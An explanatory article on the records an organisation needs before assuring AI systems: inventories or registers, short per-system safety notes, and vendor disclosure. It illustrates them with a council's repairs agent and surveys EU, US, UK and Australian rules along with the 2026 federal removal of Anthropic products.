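# AI system registers, safety notes and vendor disclosure: the records an organisation needs before it can assure capable AI

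## What AI assurance is and which records it starts from

AI assurance means gathering and checking evidence so that someone can make a justified statement about whether an AI system is safe and fit for its use. The term came from accountancy and spread to cyber security and quality management before AI. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides the work into measuring how a system behaves, evaluating its risks and effects (often against an agreed benchmark), and communicating the result to the people who rely on it.

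Some assurance work is simple, such as a workshop where staff list what might go wrong. More demanding work, called advanced assurance, includes independent audit, adversarial testing (people deliberately trying to make the system fail), evaluation of dangerous capabilities, and safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. All of this work draws on basic records: a list of the AI systems in use, a short account of what could go wrong with each, and a file of what the supplier has disclosed.

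Suppose a council landlord buys an AI agent, meaning a system that takes actions in other software as well as producing text. The agent reads 40,000 housing repair requests a year, ranks them by urgency and books contractors. About 400 of the requests are emergencies.

The council may have a policy that every emergency should get a contractor the same day, but the policy is not evidence that the agent follows it. The vendor may promise that the agent catches every gas leak, but nobody at the council has checked that claim. The vendor may also produce a test in which the agent sorted 99% of requests correctly. This is evidence, but much weaker than it sounds, because only one request in a hundred is an emergency. An agent that marked all 40,000 requests as routine would also score 99%, and would miss all 400 emergencies.

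Someone doing assurance would run the agent on requests the council has already dealt with, count how many of the known emergencies it puts at the top, and compare the count with a limit the council set beforehand. (Missing even 1% of emergencies would mean missing four a year.) They would also try requests that tenants wrote badly or in another language, check what happens when the booking software is down, and give the findings to the manager who decides whether to switch the agent on. Testing is only one part of assurance. The UK government's guide says no single technique is enough, and recommends a fuller combination of checks for high-risk uses than for low-risk ones.

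The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* notes that firms that develop AI can assure their own systems. Deployers and outside specialists can also do this work. The job title so far guarantees little about a practitioner's skills or conduct. In 2024 no chartered professional body specialised in AI assurance, and a British AI Assurance Consortium started work on a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework only in June 2026, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026).

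### Models, systems and uses; vendors and deployers

A model is the component, produced by training, that turns an input into a prediction, a ranking or a piece of text. An AI system is the model together with the software, data, permissions and people around it. The UK government's guide gives GPT-4 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system. It defines a system more narrowly than we do here, drawing the boundary around the product and treating the surrounding organisation as a separate "operational context". The wider definition suits a deployer better. In the repairs example, the agent's permission to book contractors is a large part of the reason a wrong ranking leaves a flat cold, and examining the model would not reveal that permission.

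A use case is one purpose for which someone uses a system. Suppose housing officers start using the repairs agent to guess which tenants are likely to sue over damp. The model and the system are the same, but the new use could harm different people, and the evidence about emergencies is irrelevant to it. Laws often regulate uses for this reason. The high-risk examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. The same language model could be used for all of these and for a harmless spelling checker.

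The vendor supplies the system. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, whether it built or bought it. EU law calls the company that develops a system and places it on the market a "provider". Many vendors build on a model that another company trained, so they may be unable to answer the deployer's questions from their own knowledge.

Under the EU's AI Act, an organisation that buys a system takes on the provider's duties if it changes the system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "digital omnibus" that amended the Act in July 2026, then requires the original provider to give the new one adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. This does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk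 one. A deployer considering another use should check the vendor's terms for such a statement before it starts.

### The three records

The register, which many people call an inventory, is the organisation's maintained list of its AI systems, what they are used for and who is accountable for them. The Australian Government's *AI systems register* guidance describes a table or database that covers every system, including AI features inside common software packages. Usually one central person keeps it and the owners of individual systems supply the entries. Auditors and senior managers read it, and anyone about to buy a system should too, because the organisation may already have it. A register is deliberately brief, and the Australian guidance warns against using it in place of impact assessment or risk management.

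A safety note is a short document about one system. It lists the system's use and limits, the hazards (ways in which using the system could lead to harm), the controls (measures that make a hazard less likely or less harmful), the remaining risk, and the name of the person who accepted that risk. The deployer's system owner writes it with people who know the work, which for the landlord means repairs staff. The accepting manager reads it before signing, operators read it before using the system, and an auditor may read it a year later. The vendor cannot write it alone because it does not know details of the deployment, such as how many people work on the landlord's out-of-hours desk.

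Vendor disclosure is what a supplier tells a buyer about how a system was built, tested and limited, and how it will change. The deployer's buyers read it, as does the person who writes the safety note. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "system documentation", which covers technical specifications, intended uses, capabilities and limitations, from "risk disclosure", which covers known risks, plans to reduce them and the results of safety evaluations. Buyers tend to treat the two as one, but a vendor can supply extensive documentation with almost no risk disclosure.

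"Safety note" is not a standardised name, and someone who searches an organisation's files for one will probably find something else doing part of the job:

- A risk assessment is the nearest relative. It may stop at a list of risks, with no named person accepting what remains.
- An impact assessment, or algorithmic impact assessment, concerns the consequences for people and society. The definition in the UK government's *AI Management Essentials tool* takes in foreseeable misuse as well as intended use.
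- A fundamental rights impact assessment is the version that EU law will demand from certain deployers of high-risk systems.
- A data protection impact assessment deals with personal data. The UK government's 2024 guide calls for one wherever a system uses personal data, which overstates the law; the legal test is likely high risk to individuals. Either way, it can easily leave out hazards that have little to do with data, such as a missed boiler failure.
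- In New Zealand, MBIE's *Recordkeeping checklist*, from the country's business ministry, puts purpose, risks, mitigations, limitations, test results and human oversight into a single "inventory", so that register and safety note become one document.
- Model cards and system cards look similar but come from the developer. They belong with vendor disclosure.

Other documents have the same problem. Saeri and colleagues extracted 831 measures from 13 frameworks published between 2023 and 2025. They found that authors used "risk management" and "red teaming" to mean different actions by different people, so it is safer to judge a document by its contents than by its title.

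### Who asks for the records, and with what force

The table lists the six instruments an organisation is most likely to hear about. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. NIST, the US standards institute, publishes the AI Risk Management Framework. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how US federal agencies run themselves, issued memorandum M-25-21.

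| Instrument | Register | Safety note or nearest equivalent | Vendor disclosure | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union: AI Act as amended | Public EU database of high-risk systems; no general duty to keep an internal list | Fundamental rights impact assessment by certain deployers | Technical documentation, instructions for use, written agreements with component suppliers | Law; most high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
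| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Yearly inventory of AI use cases | Impact assessment for "high-impact" uses | Mostly in a companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22 | Binding on federal agencies, with exemptions; April 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Documentation of the resources each system uses | Risk assessment and system impact assessment | Controls on suppliers | Voluntary, with certification available; 2023 |
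| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | A mechanism for inventorying systems | Written account of context, risks and impacts | Policies for third-party risk | Voluntary; 2023 |
| UK government: AI Management Essentials | "AI system record" | Impact assessment and risk assessment | Questions on whether the firm gets documents from suppliers | None; the government dropped it |
| Australian Government: register guidance | Register of all systems and uses | Separate from the register | Outside the register guidance | Recommendation |

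Of the six, only the American memorandum currently requires anyone to keep an inventory across a whole organisation, and it applies only to federal agencies. Private companies and councils that build a register mostly do so because they need one or because a customer insists. ISO/IEC 42001 becomes binding when a customer's contract requires it. Certification bodies use it to assess how an organisation manages AI, so a vendor's certificate does not show that a particular product works.

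Many summaries of the EU rules written before July 2026 give dates that are now out of date, but the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* takes the amendments into account. The original prohibitions and the duty on AI literacy have applied since 2 February 2025, and the duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Those providers must already give documentation to firms that build systems on their models, so the landlord's vendor may have useful papers now. Transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, have applied since 2 August 2026, when enforcement also began. A ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026. A grace period also ended that day for certain older systems whose synthetic content has to carry a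 machine-readable mark.

The AI literacy duty still applies, but in a weaker form. Providers and deployers must take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff, but they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it, and they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual.

The European Union has postponed the part of the AI Act that matters most for records. Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III cover the classification of high-risk systems, technical documentation, supplier agreements and the fundamental rights impact assessment. For the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the date for these sections moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety law, listed in Annex I, the date is now 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. According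 to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

The amendments also changed what some of these duties will require. A deployer's fundamental rights assessment may cross-refer to points already covered in its data protection impact assessment instead of repeating them. A provider of a high-risk system and the companies supplying its AI models, tools or components must agree in writing what information and technical access the provider will get, and breaching this duty can now lead to a fine. The deployer is not a party to that agreement, so it has to secure its own information by contract.

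The start date for registration in the EU database is less clear. The duty to register is in Article 49, in Section 5 of the chapter, and the postponement mentions only Sections 1 to 3. Read literally, Article 49 has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers systems classified under the rules in Section 1, which do not apply yet, so it probably has little practical effect before December 2027. The amending text does not resolve this, and a provider with a system close to market should take legal advice. Providers who conclude that an Annex III system poses no significant risk will still have to register it, with less information than before, and document their reasoning.

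A high-risk system on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

A British council using the repairs agent on its own tenants would fall outside the Act, but the agent's vendor might be covered. The Act applies to providers that place systems on the EU market, wherever they are established, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A vendor that also sells a high-risk system in the EU will have to prepare technical documentation for that system, and a British buyer can ask for a copy.

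Britain came close to having its own checklist, AI Management Essentials. Tech Monitor reported that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) opened a consultation in November 2024 on this self-assessment questionnaire, which drew on ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act and the NIST framework. The UK government's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2024) presented it as a check on an organisation's processes, not on AI products, and aimed it mainly at smaller firms. DSIT was also exploring whether to require suppliers to complete it before they could sell AI to government.

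DSIT will not publish its AI Management Essentials tool, and so will not require it in procurement, according to the government response in *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool*, as updated on 6 February 2026. Most of the 65 responses were positive about the idea, but a single questionnaire had to serve firms of every size, whether they built AI or bought it, and this proved a problem. Respondents also said that organisations using AI as a service often cannot see into a vendor's processes or training data, and so could not honestly answer questions about them. DSIT plans narrower guidance for small and medium-sized firms that deploy AI.

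The abandoned draft is still worth reading for its opening page. There, before any questions about fairness, risk or data, organisations report whether they keep a record of their AI systems, what proportion of those systems it covers, and whether suppliers provide documents for it. The possible answers on coverage are "all", "the majority" and "some". A firm could tick "all" in good faith after counting only the systems it already knew about. Several respondents wanted some form of audit of the answers before government relied on them.

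## Why these records come before audits, adversarial tests and safety cases

A claim that an AI system is safe has to be about a particular version, configured in a particular way and doing a particular job. The main argument for making the records first is that audits, adversarial tests and safety cases cannot produce such a claim until somebody supplies those details.

If the invented council landlord hires an auditor to examine its repairs agent, the auditor will need a scope. The auditor has to know whether the audit covers only the ranking of requests, or also the booking of contractors and housing officers' use of the agent to guess which tenants will sue. If nobody at the council has a list of uses, the auditor will have to compile one and charge the council for the time.

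A tester needs to know which version and configuration of the system they are testing. Suppose the agent catches all 400 emergencies in a test on last year's requests, and a week later the vendor replaces the underlying model. The test result then describes a system the council no longer runs. The same is true if the tester switched off the agent's booking permission for the test and the repairs team switched it on afterwards.

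A safety case needs a stated use and setting, because "the repairs agent is safe" is too vague to argue for or against. A more useful claim would be that the agent is safe enough to rank requests written in English while two members of staff watch the out-of-hours queue. Each audit or test finding also needs someone responsible for acting on it. If a tester discovers that the agent ranks "the cooker is hissing" as routine, somebody must have the authority to stop the agent from booking contractors that same afternoon, and must know that doing so is their job.

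People can start looking for faults before these records exist, but they cannot use the results to claim that the system is safe. Anyone can send the agent a message about a hissing cooker, see it ranked as routine and know that something is wrong. The records become useful afterwards, when someone has to reproduce the fault and work out where else it matters. A pass, however, is very weak evidence of safety without them, because the tester cannot say what passed.

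The table shows which facts each advanced activity takes from each record.

| Activity | From the register | From the safety note | From vendor disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Systems and uses in scope; the owner of each | Controls that staff should be applying; who accepted the remaining risk | Technical documentation, earlier test results, the access an auditor may have |
| Adversarial testing | The owner who can authorise the test; other places where the same system runs | Hazards to aim at; controls to try to defeat | Exact version and settings, known failure modes, permission to test |
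| Evaluation of dangerous capabilities | Where the model runs and what it has permission to do | Misuse that the setting makes plausible; who has access | The developer's own evaluation results and the version they apply to |
| Safety case | The use that the case covers; its owner | Setting, limits, hazards, controls, remaining risk | Evidence about the model; notice of changes |

A deployer can fill in the register and safety note columns mostly by asking its own staff, but it depends on someone else for the vendor column. This matters most for dangerous capabilities, such as helping an attacker break into computer networks, because few councils could test for those themselves and so have to rely on the developer's results.

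### The ceiling on organisation-wide claims

Senior managers often want to know about all of the organisation's AI at once. Suppose an organisation has *N* systems in use, of which *L* are in the register, and it has tested *T* of those. Coverage is *L/N*. The figure that usually reaches the board is the share of listed systems tested, *T/L*. Multiplying the two gives the share of all systems that anyone has tested:

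assured share = *T/N* = coverage × share tested

If a register covers 80% of an organisation's AI systems and 95% of the registered systems have been tested, the assured share is 0.80 × 0.95 = 76%. In an organisation with 100 systems, 80 are registered and 76 have been tested. The assurance team can name only four of the 24 untested systems, because the other 20 are not in the register. Testing the four it can name would raise the assured share to 80%, but raising it further would require someone to find unregistered systems.

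Finding the other 20 would not by itself raise the assured share. Coverage would rise to 100%, the share tested would fall to 76%, and the product of the two would stay the same. The board would see a worse number on the testing report even though nothing had got worse, which gives managers a bad reason not to look hard.

Nobody knows *N* exactly, so coverage is an estimate, usually made by comparing the register with other lists such as purchase records. The formula can also overstate assurance, because it counts a system as assured once somebody has tested it, even if the test was poor or the system failed. And it gives a spelling checker the same weight as an agent that decides which tenants wait for a gas engineer.

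The bigger problem is that unlisted systems have probably had less scrutiny, on the whole, than listed ones. Systems usually get into a register because they went through procurement, a security review or a data protection assessment, which is also when somebody examines them. A tool that a manager bought on a payment card, or an AI feature that arrived in a software update, can bypass these steps, so nobody registers or examines it. There will be exceptions, such as a carefully tested system that a clerk forgot to enter.

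So it is risky to assume that test results from listed systems also hold for unlisted ones. If tests found serious faults in 5% of listed systems, the same rate would predict one faulty system among the 20 unlisted ones, but there would be three if faults were three times as common in that group.

Some gaps in a register are deliberate. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* describes the US federal inventory, in which 56 agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report their uses, and other agencies can leave out national security uses. Those uses may get plenty of scrutiny elsewhere, but readers cannot draw conclusions about them from the inventory.

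### What an outside assessor asks for

A framework from Carnegie Mellon University gives a fairly concrete idea of what an assessor would want from an organisation. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed it for people outside the team that built and deployed the system. It consists of four tools:

- The responsibility matrix sets out how far each group of people is involved at each stage of a system's life, from deciding what problem to solve through to monitoring. The groups are leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities.
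- The interview protocol has questions for each group about each stage.
- The maturity matrix is a scoring guide with four levels, from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The assessor gives separate scores for how the team worked and for what came out of that work.
- The report template turns the scores into one overall grade, with recommendations.

The assessor first names the person in each role, then conducts interviews and requests the data, source code, models and documentation. The lowest of the four overall grades is for inadequate access, ranking below the grade for failing to meet baseline industry expectations. An organisation that cannot say who built a system or produce its documents could therefore get the lowest grade before anyone has judged the system.

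The researchers tried the framework on two real systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. They interviewed four people at a private firm about a tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already shut down. They also interviewed seven people at a public agency about a tool for allocating housing assistance, which the agency was still testing. Finally, they presented the framework to six experts in assurance, auditing or governance, most of whom thought it was sound.

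The interviews revealed that the firm had pushed for the document tool partly to show that it was doing something with AI. One designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". An end-user at the housing agency wanted to know how the model affected people further down the line and had no way to find out. Some knowledge had also been lost as people left both teams (the housing model had been through three versions of its team), and a record made at the time would have kept part of it.

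However, the researchers collected no data, performance results or documentation in either trial, so they tested only the interview half of the method and not the half that depends most on good records. The trials also show that an assessor can learn a good deal from interviews alone. This weakens any claim that assurance is impossible without documents, although the assessor still had to know whom to interview.

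A council that buys its AI would find parts of the framework hard to use, because the designers and developers work for the vendor or the company that trained the model. Three of the experts suggested changes for organisations that use other companies' models, such as adding a role for "integrators" or skipping some stages.

### Finding every use of one supplier

In 2026 the US government ordered its agencies to stop using products from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and people across the government and its contractors had to find out where those products were. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without contract terms ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk. President Trump told most agencies to stop using its products at once and gave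 the Pentagon six months to do so, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*.

A Pentagon memo of 6 March gave military commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's AI technology and extended the order to contractors' work on defence contracts. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reported that an exemption required a mission-critical use, no viable alternative and a full plan for reducing the risk. An applicant would need to know what the system did and what could go wrong with it, which is roughly what a safety note contains.

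A second memo, dated 2 April, restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory sent its contractors a letter telling them to find every use of Anthropic in their systems, report back by 1 August and remove it all by 1 September. A contractor who first heard of this from the letter had 23 days to search.

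The search was difficult because software companies buy from one another. A contractor could be using Claude inside a product sold under another company's name. In *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, the law firm Taft advised contractors to list tools built on Claude as well as Claude itself, and to check whether it was embedded in third-party platforms. A register that recorded only the seller would miss those uses. It also has to record who made the underlying model, which the organisation usually learns from the vendor.

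Civilian agencies could search the 2025 federal inventory, which includes software suppliers. GovExec counted 25 mentions of Claude in it, mostly from the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services. Those 25 are a starting list, because products that contain Claude may be listed under another name. The inventory does not cover the Pentagon's own systems, which are exempt.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that the move was about 90% complete by 10 September. He also said that the work on Maven, the military's main system for sorting and analysing intelligence, had moved "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The BBC learned in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*,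 2026). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC's story, attributed the delay to Claude's presence in several systems.

Poor records explain only part of the delay. The Air Force took seven weeks to pass on the April order in a memo of less than a page. Replacing each use also takes time after it is found. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* notes that staff must remove every integration separately, and that the replacement has to pass security reviews before it touches a classified system. The technology chief of Palantir, the company behind Maven, said in October that the switch had had no operational impact, though Palantir has an obvious interest in saying so (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

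On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California ruled that the government-wide ban was unlawful, as was the Pentagon's designation under one of two statutes. She found for the government only on a separation-of-powers claim and on claims against agencies that had done nothing about the ban or had taken only interim measures, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). Some civilian agencies had kept buying Claude despite the ban. The Federal Communications Commission ordered it in May and July, according to procurement records cited in FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026).

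The designation under the other statute still stands. A federal appeals court upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. An agency that removed Claude in the spring might therefore want a record of exactly where it had been used.

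The models were removed because of a political and contractual dispute, not a fault in them. A security flaw or a bankrupt supplier would require the same search. If the vendor in the invented landlord example had built the repairs agent on a model that its developer suddenly withdrew, the council would need to know that the agent depended on that model, and whether anything else did.

### Objections to putting records first

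**Urgent systems should not have to wait for a full register.** If the landlord discovers that its agent has been booking contractors for a month without having been tested, somebody should test it this week. The dependency argument supports completing a system's own records before testing it, but not completing the whole register before testing anything. To test the repairs agent, a tester has to know its version, settings, use and owner, but doesn't need records of other systems, such as the council's library chatbot. If the vendor responds promptly, someone could write down the essentials in an hour.

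An organisation needs a full register to make claims about all of its AI, and to carry out searches like the Pentagon's. A register also helps it decide what to test next, since the system that worries people most may not be the worst one. The organisation can build the register while running urgent tests. The Pentagon had moved Maven months before it finished with the rest, so it evidently did not wait for a complete search before dealing with a system it knew about. An organisation with no records could likewise do a quick, shallow search for other systems in the same week as its first urgent test.

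**Agents change faster than anyone can update the records.** This is a serious problem for any register that people keep by hand. A vendor can replace a model overnight, and staff can give an agent access to another program in a few clicks. At the Pentagon, people who build AI applications now choose which models to use, according to Stan's account of the Palantir interview. A yearly inventory has no chance of keeping up with that. The federal inventory for 2025, last updated on 14 April 2026, still listed Claude more than six weeks after the President had told agencies to stop using it. (It was a list for the previous year, so this was not an error, but anyone who took it for a current list would have been misled.)

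But a change that makes the record out of date usually makes the test result out of date too, and nobody can tell this has happened without a note of which version the tester used. Systems that change fast therefore need different records rather than none. Software can log the model version and settings each time the agent runs, leaving people to record what should change less often, such as what the agent may do without asking, who can extend its permissions, and which changes require a new test. If the vendor will not reveal when it changes the model, the council should treat test results as short-lived.

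**Paperwork can displace testing**, and the dependency argument does not prevent this. An organisation could fill in every field, believe it had dealt with AI risk, and never run a test. Kim and colleagues worry that organisations will use assurance frameworks, including their own, for "performative compliance". They also cite an earlier review which found that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI lacked even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective. Organisations therefore have little reason to trust a new template just because it looks thorough.

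One defence is to keep only the fields that somebody will use. Testers need the agent's version, and findings have to reach a named owner, so both stay. A paragraph on the council's commitment to responsible innovation can be left out. Another defence is to report coverage and testing together. An organisation that has registered every system but tested none has an assured share of 100% × 0%, which is zero. Even with these measures, if a team has one person and a dangerous system already running, that person should record the bare minimum and start testing.

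**The hardest objection to answer is that there is little direct evidence that registers reduce harm.** The Carnegie Mellon trials show that interviews can bring problems to light, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone fixed those problems or whether fewer people were harmed. They say a true test of effectiveness would be a randomised study that followed organisations over several years, and they did not attempt one. The federal inventory doesn't measure harm either. Its total more than doubled from 1,757 uses in 2024, but the rise could come from more AI, better reporting or both. The Anthropic case shows why an organisation might need a list of suppliers, but it does not show that agencies with better lists did any better.

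The case for records therefore rests mostly on logic, since an organisation cannot make a justified claim about a system it has not identified. Whether such claims lead to fewer missed gas leaks is an empirical question that depends on how good the tests are and whether managers act on the results. If managers do nothing, a register could be essential to assurance and still prevent no harm.

An organisation can collect some evidence of its own without much effort. It could pick a model supplier at random, ask for a list of every system that depends on it, and time how long the answer takes. A few weeks later it could check how many systems the list had missed. It could also note whether each AI system that causes trouble was in the register at the time. If most of the trouble comes from systems that were listed and tested, the organisation should probably spend its money on better tests.

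## Deciding what counts as one system and what to record about it

Whoever sets up a register first has to decide whether each row stands for a model, a product, a system or a use case. Each choice leaves something out. Suppose the invented council landlord pays for one general chatbot, and staff use it both to tidy up meeting notes and to summarise evidence for eviction hearings. A list of products would have a single row for the chatbot and would not show that staff use it for eviction hearings.

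| One row for each | Questions the list can answer | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Which companies' models do we depend on? | What people use the model for and what other software it can reach |
| Product | What have we bought, and from whom? | Different uses of the same product; the models inside it |
| System | What can it reach, and who can switch it off? | A risky use among harmless ones |
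| Use case | Who could be harmed, and how badly? | Uses that share a model, a login or a fault |

Canada's bank regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), organises its rules around models. Its *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, defines a model inventory as the system of record for all models whose inherent risk (the risk before considering controls) is more than negligible. Organising records by model works well for a credit-scoring model that does one job, but less well for a language model that can do thousands.

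The British government's Redbox shows why it is hard to decide what counts as one system. It let civil servants switch between several language models. The official record, DSIT's *Redbox*, reports over 2,000 users and lists tasks such as summarising documents and shortening speeches, followed by "many many others". A register that listed products would have one row for all of this, while one that listed models would have several rows but still not show what people used them for. A list of every use would never be finished.

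Governments have mostly chosen to list AI by use case, because the possible harm depends so much on the use. US federal agencies do this under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), and the Western Australian Government builds its state-wide register from assessments of a "use case" or "project". But such a list can separate uses that rely on the same model. If the landlord listed "ranking repairs" and "booking contractors" without linking them, someone could suspend the first after a fault and leave the second running on the same faulty model.

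Two linked lists, one of systems and one of uses, work best for most organisations, and two tabs in a spreadsheet are enough to hold them. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which publishes the AI policy for federal agencies there, does something close to this internally. According to its *AI transparency statement*, each computer system has an owner, each AI use case has an executive sponsor, and an internal register holds all the use cases. The split is useful because owners and sponsors know different things. At the landlord, an IT manager may know how to cut off the agent's access, while the head of housing decides whether officers may use the agent to guess which tenants will sue.

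An organisation still needs a rule for separating one system from another. A workable one is to treat two things as separate systems if someone could update one, switch it off or change its permissions without changing the other. A new use case begins when different people could be harmed or a mistake would have different consequences. Predicting which tenants will sue would therefore be a new use case, but making the repairs agent's text messages friendlier would not.

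### Hard cases

AI features inside existing software belong in the register too. OMB tells agencies to include them, and the example entries in the National AI Centre's *AI systems register template* (2025), from the Australian government, include Salesforce Einstein, an AI feature of a widely used customer database. The feature should have its own row, linked to the software that contains it, because any security review of that software may be older than the feature. If the landlord's housing database acquires a button that summarises complaints, the new row is for the summariser. (Finding out that the button exists is a separate problem.)

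A row for every autocomplete function would make the register unusable. OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses of off-the-shelf software collectively, including transcribing meetings, drafting documents and unlocking a phone by facial recognition. Agencies must still report a use individually if it is high-impact, because a common use can be dangerous in the wrong setting. For example, one of the 20 is prioritising internal help desk tickets, which is technically very similar to what the repairs agent does. Mistakes in ranking tickets usually cause only a minor delay, but ranking a repair request too low could leave a family in a flat with a gas leak.

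The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* lets Australian agencies treat a general chatbot such as Microsoft Copilot as one complex use case, with the precautions that its riskiest use requires, or handle each use separately, with its own owner and register entry. The first option is simple, but if a single team does something risky, tidying up notes needs the same precautions as summarising eviction evidence. The second is impractical for hundreds of trivial uses. The landlord would do better to combine the two, with one row for a written list of permitted everyday uses and a separate row for each use that could seriously affect a tenant. Staff then need to know that a use outside the list requires a new entry.

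An agent with its own login should have its own row, even if the vendor sells it as part of another product. The login determines what the agent can reach, and two copies of the same agent can have very different permissions. If an agent works through an employee's login instead, the row should record that, because the logs may not show which of them took an action such as cancelling an appointment.

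Pilots belong in the register too. The National AI Centre's template has a "pilot" status, but its instructions are to log a system once the organisation has approved it, which is too late if a team is already trying an unapproved tool on tenants' messages. OMB's inventory starts earlier, when a use is still in development or an agency is still buying it. A sensible minimum for a smaller organisation is to register a pilot before it uses real data or affects real people, and to record an end date so that it doesn't become permanent unnoticed.

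The row should also be kept after the system is retired. OMB requires agencies to report a retired use for one more year and never to reuse its identifier. A council may want to keep the row for longer, since a tenant could challenge a decision years after the tool that influenced it was retired.

Spreadsheets are perhaps the most awkward case. Suppose a council housing officer once fitted a formula to past rent arrears, and colleagues still use the resulting score to decide whom to visit. The formula is a predictive model that affects people, even though nobody sold it to the council as AI. Respondents to OSFI's consultation complained that its definition of a model was too broad, but OSFI deliberately kept it broad and expected institutions to match their effort to the risk rating.

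AI Forum New Zealand's *Develop an AI System Inventory* suggests recording whether each system uses machine learning or fixed rules. An organisation can then list both kinds without a long argument about which ones count as AI. For a spreadsheet, it is more useful to ask whether someone uses its output to make a decision about a person, so one that only adds up invoices can be left out.

### The minimum set of fields

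Twelve fields, plus a name and an identifier, are enough for most systems. The table gives the reason for each one and compares the set with the Australian template, OMB's guidance and the EU AI Act's *Annex VIII*, which lists what companies and public bodies must enter in the EU database of high-risk systems.

| Field | Why someone will need it | Australian template | OMB guidance | Annex VIII |
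|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Somebody has to act on a fault | Yes | Contact email only | Contact details of the provider or deployer |
| Purpose | Evidence about one use may not apply to another | Yes, with limits and foreseeable misuse | Yes, with expected benefits | Yes |
| People affected | What they could lose largely decides the risk tier | Yes | Impacts, for deployed high-impact uses | Only in summaries of impact assessments |
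| Vendor | The owner needs to know whom to ask | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Underlying model and version | A new version can invalidate old tests | Only in some example names | No | No |
| Data | Private data needs protection; poor data causes errors | Yes | Yes | Brief description |
| Permissions and actions allowed | They limit the damage the system can do by itself | No | No; outputs only | No |
| Human review point | A reviewer has to know what to check, and when | No | No; asks about operator training and fail-safes | No |
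| Risk tier | It decides how much work the system needs | Yes | High-impact or not | Depends on the section the provider fills in |
| Status | A live system needs attention before a retired one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence held | An assessor has to be able to find it | No | Mostly yes-or-no answers, for deployed high-impact uses | Certificates, declaration of conformity, assessment summaries |
| Last review | An old entry may be wrong | Registration date only | No; yearly inventory | No, but entries must stay up to date |

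The differences make sense given who reads each list. OMB's inventory is partly for the public, so agencies must write in plain language and may not withhold an entry to avoid embarrassment. The EU database describes products on the market, and a public authority that deploys one adds only five items: two sets of contact details, a link to the provider's entry and summaries of two impact assessments (the second only where it applies). Neither list was meant to help a repairs manager deal with a problem overnight. The Australian template is the best starting point for an ordinary organisation, but it needs the missing fields added.

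The EU database has also become slightly less useful to buyers. Since the 2026 amendments, a provider that argues its system is not high-risk, despite being in a listed high-risk area, no longer has to summarise its grounds or list the countries where it sells the system. The provider must still enter the legal condition it relies on.

OMB's guidance has 23 general fields and nine more for high-impact uses, but a form this long can still leave out important details. One of the nine records whether the agency tested the system before deployment. An agency can truthfully answer "yes" after testing a version it no longer runs, or after a test that the system failed. The evidence field should link to the test report and give its date, the version tested and the result in a few words. The nine fields apply only to fully deployed uses, so an agency can run a high-impact pilot without filling them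 in.

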